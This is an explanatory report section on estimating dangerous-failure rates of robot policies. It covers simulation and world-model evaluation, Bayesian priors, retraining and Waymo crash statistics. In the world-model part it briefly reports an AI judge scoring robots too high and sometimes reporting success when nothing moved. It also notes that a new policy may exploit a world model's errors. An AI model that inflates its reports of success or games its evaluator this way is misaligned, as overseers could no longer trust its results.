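In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method, which they called SureSim, to a Franka arm. They photographed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and turned the photographs into 3D models. They tested two policies. One was a *diffusion policy*, which generates each motion from random noise and had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy that they had fine-tuned on seven objects.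 Each experiment used 60 pairs, with results scored from 0 to 1 to allow partial credit. For the diffusion policy, each physical result was the average of five runs.

| Policy | Average physical score | Correlation between physical and simulated scores | Variance of physical scores | Variance of differences | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
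| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. For π0 with four positions, Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulations, but nearly all the benefit came from the first 5,000.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) used the method for a harder grasp, in which a Franka arm had to pick up an E-shaped block. For each of two policies, the researchers ran three sets of 20 pairs, 1,000 further simulations and 300 physical reference trials. The better policy succeeded in 65% of the reference trials. The three sets of 20 physical trials gave estimates of 75%, 55% and 75% alone, and 70%, 66% and 71% when combined with the simulations. The combined estimates were much closer together, though all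 three were too high.

A related method, *control variates*, also multiplies the simulated results by the coefficient that minimizes the variance. With unlimited simulation, it removes a fraction r² of the variance, where r is the correlation between physical and simulated results. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) used it to estimate a car's average distance from the nearest vehicle at intersections, for which the correlation was 0.995. There, 138 pairs and 781 further simulations matched the precision of 807 real drives. For a walking robot's speed errors, the correlation was only 0.07, and the method barely reduced the variance with 200 pairs. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62, but training it used up 50 of the pairs, and the variance fell by only 6%. *Sim2Val* equates this gain with 38% more physical tests. However, variance is inversely proportional to the number of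 tests, so about 6% more would have given the same reduction.

Control variates can also give false confidence. In experiments on artificial data, Badithela and colleagues found that the method's intervals were narrower than SureSim's mainly when they missed the true average too often.

### Why the savings disappear for rare failures

Each result is 1 if a dangerous failure occurs and 0 otherwise. If the physical failure rate p is small, the variance of the physical results is close to p. Paired physical and simulated results differ only when the simulation misses a failure or shows one that doesn't occur physically, so the variance of their difference is close to the combined rate of these two errors. Prediction-powered inference therefore saves physical trials only if these errors are rarer than physical failures.

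At ordinary success rates, a simulator can easily be accurate enough to help. If a policy fails 40% of the time, a simulator that predicts four picks in five correctly can help a little. At the strike target, the simulator would have to be wrong on fewer than one pick in 1.2 million. The last row of the SureSim table shows that the problem already appears at a score of 0.98.

If 300 pairs contain no failure of either kind, every difference is zero and so is the correction. The estimate then equals the simulated failure rate, perhaps 10⁻⁸, but its apparent precision is misleading because a single missed failure would have raised it to 0.33%. A valid upper bound has to allow for missed failures that the 300 pairs happened not to include, so it is about 1%. Even if a 25% saving carried over, the strike target would still require 2.7 million physical picks.

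More elaborate weighting doesn't solve this, because if no physical trial contains a dangerous failure, every weighted average of the results is zero. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) gives more weight to physical trials whose results its simulators predict with more confidence. It proves that this weighting beats a plain average only when it reduces variance by more than the squared bias it introduces.

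Measuring near misses is more promising. The smallest distance between the gripper and a hand varies from trial to trial, so a few dozen pairs can be enough to check whether the simulator predicts it well. But knowing the average distance precisely does not give the probability of a strike. The assessor would also need to assume how often extremely small distances occur. A frozen camera image might cause most of them yet never occur in an ordinary trial. Luo and colleagues restrict their method to averages and leave such extremes to future work.

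### Bounds that allow for a stated shift

Vincent and colleagues show how to use a simulator known to be inaccurate. The assessor states a limit α on how much higher the physical failure rate could be than the simulated one. The bound on the physical failure rate is then the Clopper–Pearson bound from the simulated trials plus α. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by varying its starting position more than the original simulation had. The bounds kept their stated confidence as long as the change in the failure rate stayed within α.

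The values of α in that check ranged from 0 to 0.15. For a dangerous failure, α has to be about as small as the target, because even an α of 10⁻⁴ raises a simulated bound of 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁴. Vincent and colleagues concede that choosing α "may be challenging". Three hundred clean pairs would justify an α of 1%, which leads to the same result as the transfer argument.

Ignoring a small shift between simulation and the physical robot can make a bound calculated from simulation unreliable. Suppose a policy fails once in 100 million simulated picks and once in 5 million physical ones. The difference is less than two failures in 10 million picks, too small for any practical physical test to detect. If the assessor runs 30 million simulated picks and calculates a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, Vincent and colleagues' formula gives only about a 4% chance that the bound will be at or above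 the physical failure rate.

Assuming a proportional shift, for example that physical failures are at most ten times as frequent as simulated ones, can underestimate the rate of dangerous failures. The evidence for such a factor would come mostly from common failures such as missed grasps, and dangerous failures can have different causes. If the simulator contains no smeared lenses, its rate of strikes caused by smeared lenses is zero, so multiplying that rate by ten gives an estimate of zero for the physical robot too.

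Because simulated trials are easy to run, developers may also be tempted to test many policies and report the one with the lowest bound. If 20 equally good policies each get a 95% bound, the chance that the lowest bound is valid can be as low as 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Vincent and colleagues correct for this by raising the confidence level of each bound, here to 99.74%, which roughly doubles the number of failure-free simulated trials needed for each policy.

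### Learned video simulators

A conventional simulator calculates motion from equations and needs a 3D model of every object. A *world model* is a neural network trained on robot videos to predict the next camera images from the robot's actions. The policy receives the generated images and chooses its next action, and a person or another AI model judges the resulting video. Setting up a new scene may take only a photograph or a written description.

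Researchers mostly judge world models by whether they rank policies correctly. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model preserved the ranking but was poor at showing realistic contact with objects. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between predicted and real success rates as its main measure of quality. This correlation can be high even when the predictions are far off, because a model that overestimates every policy's success rate by 15 percentage points still has a perfect correlation.

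Recent models rank policies very well. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies whose success rates in LIBERO, a conventional simulated benchmark, ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. *DreamTrue* (2026) covered 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty for two-armed robots, and also used a conventional simulator as the reference.

| World model | Rank correlation | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|
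| PrimeSim | 1.00 | 2.8 points |
| Comparison model in the PrimeSim tests | 0.90 | 8.3 points |
| DreamTrue | 0.94 | 7.1 points |

An average error of 2.8 points is excellent for choosing between policies, but it is about 34,000 times the strike target. The comparison model also underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. Because the references were simulators, these errors do not include the gap between simulation and a physical robot.

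Some studies compare simulated results with results from physical robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six policies in 90 sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983. However, the world model received the actions recorded in the physical sessions, so the policies never had to react to generated images. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran 20 physical and 50 simulated trials per policy and found a correlation of 0.88.

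The errors are often in the unsafe direction, making policies look better than they are. The model that DreamTrue improved on tended to show tasks as completed after failed grasps. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier for the policies than they were in reality. The judge can add to the error. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with people's on about 100 videos and found that the AI judge scored the robot about one point higher on a scale from 0 to 5. It sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved.

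A simulation can match the robot's real success rate and still produce unrealistic failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models on pairs of scenes in which a policy's success rate changed from one scene to the other. The models understated the change in 95.2% of cases. An assessor who used them to find where a policy becomes dangerous could easily overestimate the range of conditions in which the policy is safe. Generated video also contains no direct measurement of force, so it cannot show whether contact with a hand exceeded the ISO limit.

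*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, adds that a world model that ranks existing policies well may not rank new ones well. A new policy may reach situations that the world model has not learned, or exploit one of its errors.

### What simulation can support

An assessor can use a simulator to find dangerous failures even without evidence that the simulator is accurate, because physical trials can check each finding. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace and used a world model to predict what the policy would do. In one predicted scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. When the researchers rebuilt the scenes with physical props, they saw the unsafe behaviour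 again. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, for the reasons given earlier for scenario searches.

| Evidence that the simulator matches the robot | What the assessor can use it for |
|---|---|
| None yet | Finding dangerous scenes to repeat physically, and rejecting policies that fail there |
| Correct rankings of similar policies on physical robots | Choosing which policies to test physically |
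| Dozens to hundreds of random pairs, with well-correlated results | Estimating ordinary success rates with fewer physical trials |
| 300 random pairs with no missed dangerous failure | A bound of about 1% on dangerous failures, which the physical trials may give by themselves |
| Millions of such pairs, or another sound reason to limit missed failures to about the target rate | A bound near the target for dangerous failures |

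The "other sound reason" in the last row would probably have to come from engineering. Engineers can measure the contact force on an instrumented dummy, the friction of wet tins and the longest delay in the control system, then set the simulator to the worst value of each. If every physical failure would also occur under those settings, the simulated bound applies to the robot.

However, the worst values may not be the hardest ones for a learned policy, as with the extreme scenes proposed for vehicle tests. The assessor would therefore have to simulate the whole range of each parameter, and would still need a separate argument about faults and human behaviour that the simulator does not include.

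## Combining test results with earlier evidence

The test lengths calculated so far are based only on what happens during the test. To show a rate below one strike in 10,000 hours, the picking arm needs 30,000 hours without a strike, however many policies its developer has built. An assessor who has other reasons to trust the policy may want to include them in the calculation. Bayesian inference is the standard way to do this and, unlike a confidence bound, it also gives a probability that this particular arm meets its target.

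### Bayesian updating

The assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. After the test, the assessor multiplies each probability by the chance that an arm with that rate would have produced the observed results, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. For a test of T hours without a dangerous failure, the multiplier for a rate of r per hour is e^(−rT), so the test shifts probability from high rates to low ones.

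Suppose the assessor is 70% sure that the arm's rate is 10⁻⁵ strikes per hour, and thinks the rate is otherwise 3 × 10⁻⁴. The arm then runs for 10,000 hours without a strike. The probability of that result is 0.905 at the low rate and 0.050 at the high one, so the assessor should now be 98% sure of the low rate. The 10,000 hours are a third of the usual test length for a limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour.

However, the answer depends heavily on the second rate, which the assessor chose almost arbitrarily. If that rate had been 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, just over the limit, the same clean test would have left the assessor 86% sure.

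### Even odds after a clean test

One way to avoid made-up numbers is to treat every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. Under this uniform prior, the chance that the next m trials are clean after n clean ones is

∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If m equals n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one half. A thousand clean picks therefore give only about an even chance that the next thousand will be clean.

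In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the same result for continuous operation, where the chance of t more failure-free hours after T failure-free hours is T/(T + t). Without other evidence, anyone who wants even odds of 10⁹ failure-free hours must therefore first observe 10⁹ failure-free hours.

This is no more pessimistic than the rule of three. Under the same prior, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 3/T is e⁻³, or 5%, so 30,000 clean hours still support a 95% upper limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour. But the company's 400 arms together work 30,000 hours in two weeks, and the chance that they all go a year without a strike is only 3.6%.

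Littlewood and Strigini admit that a uniform prior is unrealistic, so they also ask what prior would be enough to support a strong conclusion. In one of their examples, someone sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million. They must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so nearly all their confidence comes from the prior.

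Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In tests of a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the mean time to failure estimated at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the new estimate. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available could validate complex software to levels such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour before it went into service.

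Littlewood and Strigini stand by their earlier message in their 2011 review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Other writers had credited them with fixed limits on what anyone can demonstrate, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, but they reply that they never set any and that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt had shifted from the length of the test to whether it would detect every failure.

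### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can seldom defend a complete prior, but may be able to defend one statement about it, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour". *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only that statement and gives the result for the least favourable prior consistent with it.

Let λ be the limit to be shown, and suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that the true rate is no higher than ε, which is far below λ. The least favourable prior has two parts:

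- All of θ goes on ε itself, the highest rate the statement allows, because a lower rate would make the clean test more likely and so increase the posterior confidence.
- The remaining 1 − θ goes just above λ. A much worse arm would probably have failed during the test, so the clean result would count strongly against it.

After T clean hours, the probability that the arm meets the limit is then at least

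θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−λT))

If ε is small enough, e^(−εT) is close to 1. Setting the expression to 0.95 and solving for T gives

T = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / λ

| Prior confidence θ | Factor to divide by λ | Clean hours to show 10⁻⁴ per hour | Clean hours to show 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.14 | 51,000 | 51 million |
| 50% | 2.94 | 29,000 | 29 million |
| 80% | 1.56 | 16,000 | 16 million |
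| 90% | 0.75 | 7,500 | 7.5 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A prior confidence of 50% barely shortens the test compared with the ordinary factor of 3.00, while 90% cuts it to a quarter. At 95%, the assessor needs no test because the prior already contains the conclusion.

The rate in the prior statement, ε, also affects how long each test must be. Each test becomes 11% longer if ε is a tenth of λ and twice as long if ε is half of λ. No amount of failure-free testing can support a limit below ε, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates.

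The least favourable prior also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked out the case where a wider safety calculation needs a single failure probability. They were responding to an argument they had met during the licensing of Sizewell B, roughly that fair confidence in 10⁻⁴ failures per demand makes it safe to treat 10⁻³ as the true figure. Without test results, that argument requires 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴, because the remaining doubt could be about a system that always fails. For an assessor who is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 5 × 10⁻⁴, 50 failure-free demands lower the figure to use from about 10⁻² to 5.7 × 10⁻⁴.

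A third possible claim is about future operation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the lowest chance that the next m demands will be failure-free. If the assessor is 50% sure that the failure rate is negligible, then after n failure-free trials, the chance that the next n will also be failure-free is at least 83%, compared with about 50% under the uniform prior. With 90% prior confidence, the chance is at least 97%.

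A prior that looks cautious can still make an assessment too optimistic. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the policy is good and assumes that a bad policy would fail on every pick. A single clean pick then rules out a bad policy and leaves the assessor certain that the policy is good. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) warn about this problem in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*.

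All these results also assume independent trials, and the correlations discussed earlier would weaken them.

### Zhao and colleagues' figures for automated vehicles

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general form of the basic result above and applies it to deaths per mile. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The ordinary formula, which the RAND study used, requires 275 million death-free miles to show at 95% confidence that an automated vehicle does no worse. Zhao and colleagues instead assumed that the developer had aimed for a rate 100 times lower than the human rate.

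| Prior confidence that the vehicle meets the developer's goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The simplified formula gives the same figures after adding 1% to each of its results to allow for a goal of λ/100. In a less demanding case, with a limit of 10⁻³ failures per mile and a goal of 10⁻⁴, 90% prior confidence shortens the test from about 3,000 miles to 830.

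The advantage disappears if a failure occurs. To show a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the ordinary bound needs 1.15 billion miles, but the conservative method with 90% prior confidence needs 3.88 billion. For the conservative method, the factor (miles multiplied by the limit) rises from 0.75 with no deaths to about 16 with one. In the least favourable case, a vehicle that met its goal would cause only one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a single death is strong evidence that the vehicle missed its goal. An assessor who uses a strong prior to shorten a test has to accept the longer test if a failure occurs, and cannot switch back to the ordinary formula after seeing one.

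### What could justify a prior for a learned policy

The prior confidence must come from evidence other than the test itself, so physical trials that helped establish it cannot also count toward the 7,500 hours.

Some people infer a failure rate from compliance with a development standard. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports, without endorsing the reasoning, that some claim 90% confidence in 10⁻⁴ failures per demand because the developers followed the SIL 4 requirements. Strigini and Povyakalo say there is no scientific basis for inferring a particular failure rate from a set of precautions. In their view, careful development is better evidence that software has no dangerous faults at all. The absence of such faults is plausible for a small, simple program, but not for a network that turns camera images into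 arm motion.

A developer's earlier products provide evidence that is easier to quantify. Suppose each new policy has the same unknown chance of meeting the goal, and the assessor starts with a uniform prior for that chance. If all n earlier policies met the goal, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), as Littlewood and Strigini calculate. Eight successes would therefore justify 90% confidence that the next policy will meet the goal.

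But someone first has to establish that the eight policies met the goal of 10⁻⁵ strikes per hour, a tenth of the strike limit. That takes 300,000 hours without a strike for each policy, or 2.4 million in total. The saving is about 22,000 hours of testing on the ninth policy. The company's 400 arms could collect the 2.4 million hours in three years of ordinary work if each policy stayed unchanged for four and a half months and the company recorded every strike. The ninth policy would also have to resemble the others, and nobody has a measure of similarity for software, let alone for policies trained on different data.

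Formal proof can give strong confidence in a simple component. Zhao and colleagues expect most of the prior confidence in a vehicle to come from a separate safety system, such as one that brings it to a stop, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. The picking arm's equivalent is its protective stop. Confidence in the stop supports a prior about people being struck while it is in place, but not about drops or hazardous handovers, which it does not prevent.

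Simulation is the most readily available source of earlier evidence, but the hardest to convert into a prior confidence. If the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the simulator leaves out some important cause of strikes, no number of clean simulated picks can raise the prior confidence above 80%. A prior confidence of 80% would still reduce the strike test from 30,000 hours to 16,000. The 20% is itself a judgement, and nobody gets regular feedback on dangerous-failure rates of one in 10,000 hours. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they get such feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do.

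No one yet knows how any of these kinds of evidence relates to the failure rates of learned policies. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) called justifying strong enough priors an unsolved problem, and it still seems to be one for robots. If an assessor claims 90% prior confidence when the evidence justifies only 50%, the guaranteed confidence after 7,500 clean hours is 68%, not 95%.

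It therefore seems best for the assessor to first report the test result without a prior, then state how much prior confidence the stronger claim would need. A reader who thinks 90% prior confidence is too high can then look up the test length for 80% or 50%.

### Evidence after retraining

Companies retrain policies often, sometimes before the old version has finished its test. The assessor can respond in three ways.

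Discarding the old version's evidence each time a policy is updated is the safest option, but it requires another 30,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure. Keeping all of it treats the two versions as one policy, which is justified only if the assessor is certain the new version is no worse. The assessor can also give the old evidence partial weight, depending on how confident they are that the new version is no worse.

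Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the old policy meets its limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The new policy can miss the limit only if the old one did or if the new one is worse. In the worst case, these two possibilities never overlap, so their probabilities add up to 15% and the guaranteed confidence in the new policy is 85%. If the company makes five such updates without new testing, the guaranteed confidence falls to 45%. With 99% confidence in each update, it would be 90% after all five.

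New tests can make up the difference. Zhao and colleagues' second theorem gives the number of miles for a vehicle whose old version has driven 69 million death-free miles and just reached 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles for the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed, because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version's rate was very low but knows about the new one only by comparison. For the picking arm, the same theorem implies that a retrained policy needs about 12,500 clean hours if the old one passed a 7,500-hour test and the prior confidence in the update is 90%. A longer record for the old policy hardly helps, because it could mean that the old policy was exceptionally good and the new one is not.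 Without new tests, the guarantee cannot exceed 89%.

The assessor also needs a reason to believe that the update did not make the system less safe. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) compares several such reasons. The most convincing for a robot is the addition of an independent monitor that can only stop a dangerous motion. The new system then fails only in scenes where the old one would have failed too. There are exceptions, such as a stop that makes the gripper drop its load. Fixing a known defect is weaker evidence because fixes can introduce new faults, especially when they involve retraining a network.

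A steady record of improvement doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues fitted trend models to 51 months of data on Waymo *disengagements*, in which a human driver takes over from the automated vehicle, and found the models useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. The latest update might have made the vehicle much worse, and this would not show in the trend until the next failures.

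Littlewood and colleagues identify a subtler mistake, using the old system's posterior as the prior for the new one. This is optimistic even if the new system is certain to be no worse. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the old policy is bad and fails once in ten picks, and that an update would improve such a policy to one failure in 10,000. After the update, 100 picks without a failure should barely lower that 10%, because a policy that fails once in 10,000 picks will pass this test 99% of the time. With the old policy's distribution as the prior, the same result would practically eliminate the bad case, because a policy that fails once in ten picks would almost never pass.

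### A changed operational profile

If an unchanged policy moves to a new site, the old test results can still give a bound, provided that the assessor recorded how many trials belonged to each class of scene. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows that the bound given earlier for scenario classes, 3 × the largest value of fᵢ/nᵢ at 95% confidence, still holds if fᵢ is the share of class i in the new profile. This bound needs no prior. If the original trials were divided among the classes in proportion to the original profile, the bound increases by the same factor as the class share that grew most in proportion to its original size.

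One example has 3,000 clean tests in five classes, one of which has only six tests. With the original profile, the 95% bound is 10⁻³. If the smallest class's share rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the formula gives 5.1 × 10⁻², while the exact bound, calculated numerically, is 4.0 × 10⁻². An older formula by Ehrenberger gives 2.1 × 10⁻³ for the same case, about a twentieth of the exact bound.

Relatively few extra tests in rare classes can protect against changes in how common each class is. Adding 300 tests to the smallest class would keep the bound at or below about 2.3 × 10⁻³ if any one class's share grew by ten percentage points. Adding 300 tests to every class would keep it at 10⁻³.

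The reduction in testing is greater for the picking arm. Suppose a hand is in the bin during one pick in 1,000, so the strike test of 3.6 million picks includes 3,600 with a hand. At a site where a hand is present during one pick in 100, the bound would be ten times higher. The assessor could prevent this increase by adding 32,400 picks with a dummy hand to the original test. These would take 270 hours, less than 1% of the original test time.

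This works only for changes between classes the assessor has defined, so it would not cover a site where packers wear gloves if the test used bare hands.

### "Proven in use"

Suppliers often argue that a product is safe because it has already worked well elsewhere. Salako and colleagues explain that IEC 61508 accepts such "proven in use" evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They consider this too strict, because small changes seldom reduce reliability drastically, and experience with a slightly different system still provides some evidence. Other fields allow comparisons between similar systems. In the United States, a medical device can get simplified approval if its manufacturer shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the previous one.

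The strict rule suits learned policies better, because a small change in the training data or the lighting can have a large effect. An assessor who relaxes it should at least treat each type of dangerous failure separately. Suppose a supplier's arms, all running the same version of the policy, have worked for 3 million hours in clothing warehouses without striking anyone or dropping an item over 1 kg. The company's own warehouse has fewer people but much heavier goods. The assessor might reasonably be 90% confident that strikes will be no more frequent there, but could not be as confident about drops.

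If the supplier's logs include item weights, the assessor can calculate an upper limit on the drop rate instead of guessing. The 3 million hours support a limit of 10⁻⁶ drops per hour in the clothing warehouses. If heavy items (over 1 kg) made up 1% of picks there and make up 30% in the new warehouse, the limit rises to 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the target. To reach the target, the company would need another 7.2 million picks of heavy items without a drop. That would take 60,000 hours, compared with 90,000 without the supplier's record.

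## Evidence from service: automated vehicles and robot fleets

Driverless taxis have a real service record, several times longer than the supplier's hypothetical 3 million hours in clothing warehouses. Before that record existed, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, calculated how much driving it would take to show that such vehicles were safe. Their calculation applies to robots almost unchanged, but the taxis' service record is harder to reproduce with robots.

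### The RAND study

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took human drivers as their benchmark. In 2013, US traffic had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The study asks three questions about each of these rates:

| Miles needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| show, without a single failure, that the rate is no higher than the benchmark | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
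| estimate a rate equal to the benchmark to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show that a vehicle 20% safer than human drivers is in fact safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All the figures are for 95% confidence, and those in the last row also give the test an 80% chance of succeeding. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. This fleet would need 12.5, 400 and 500 years to drive the three distances listed for deaths.

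The first row uses the zero-failure formula. For the second, the assessor needs (1.96/0.2)², or 96, failures, however rare they are. The third depends on the gap between the vehicle's rate λ and the human rate H:

miles = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

A vehicle 20% safer than human drivers would be expected to have about 99 deaths over those 11 billion miles. If it were only 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles. A large improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate. For a vehicle with 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, an exact calculation gives an 87% chance of success after about 8 million miles, compared with the 161 million in the table.

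At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, human driving causes 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. The injury rate is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about twice the picking arm's target for drops. Driving the 275 million miles takes 11 million hours, while demonstrating the arm's target for hazardous handovers requires 30 million hours.

Kalra and Paddock consider their figures optimistic because they calculated them as if the human rate were known. One study they cite suggests that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. The human rate also changes over time, and has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. They conclude that test driving alone cannot establish that automated vehicles are safe before their release, at least for deaths and injuries.

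### What driverless taxis have since shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive said the total was above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. It weights each area by how much its own vehicles drive there and counts crashes regardless of fault. The table shows approximate counts calculated from Waymo's percentages. The ranges do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

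| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed as the fleet has grown. Waymo's first peer-reviewed comparison of this kind, which covered 7.1 million miles, found an 80% reduction.

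The reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers varies widely by crash type. Waymo vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes instead of 169, a reduction of only 48%. In most of these, the other driver probably hit the Waymo vehicle from behind.

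An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports that explanation. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo vehicles rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, but were themselves rear-ended only 40% less often. They read the crash reports that operators filed with the US government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would report to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, they counted 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, against 900,509 in about 222 billion human miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% range of roughly 60% to 76%.

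The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates that were lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is very weak evidence because it rests on about 555,000 miles, in which human drivers would have had roughly two crashes at the study's average rate.

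The two comparisons agree on relative rates but not on absolute ones. Auto Service World reports that IIHS found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo's own figures are 0.67 and 3.77. IIHS counted only crashes that people would normally report, while Waymo added an allowance for the 32% of human injury crashes that never reach the police. Without that allowance, Waymo's 82% reduction would be about 74%. Both pairs of figures give a reduction of just over 80% because each study counted Waymo and human crashes in roughly the same way. A robot's target, such as 10⁻⁷ per hour, is an absolute rate, so a counting difference of this size would not cancel out.

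### Objections to the comparison

Crashes involving driverless vehicles injure people less often partly because many of the vehicles are empty. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measures the effect on severity across all US operators, using crashes that involved an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Someone was hurt in 13.8% of these crashes when the driverless vehicle was empty, 43.8% when it was occupied, and 65.6% when a human was driving. Empty vehicles explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes.

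Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer about how often crashes happen. The equivalent precaution for the picking arm is to count strikes against a dummy at an empty workstation as well as strikes against people.

Jang also found that tows in the federal data are a poor measure of crash severity for automated vehicles. Operators reported 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's did. Fleet operators recover any vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, even if it is barely scratched. Damage can't explain the difference, since the automated vehicle is usually the one standing still.

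The wording of a report can also affect how a crash is classified. Jang used a language model to classify the operators' written accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle. The model classified only 7 of these the same way, apparently because the accounts came from the operators. A robot company that classifies its incidents from its own technicians' notes could expect the same bias.

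Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety benchmark far too low, and the human average does include drunk and drowsy drivers. Insurance data partly address this objection. Waymo describes a study of 25 million miles in which its vehicles had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models, which have better safety equipment. The comparison with recent models reduces the differences between the cars but not between the drivers.

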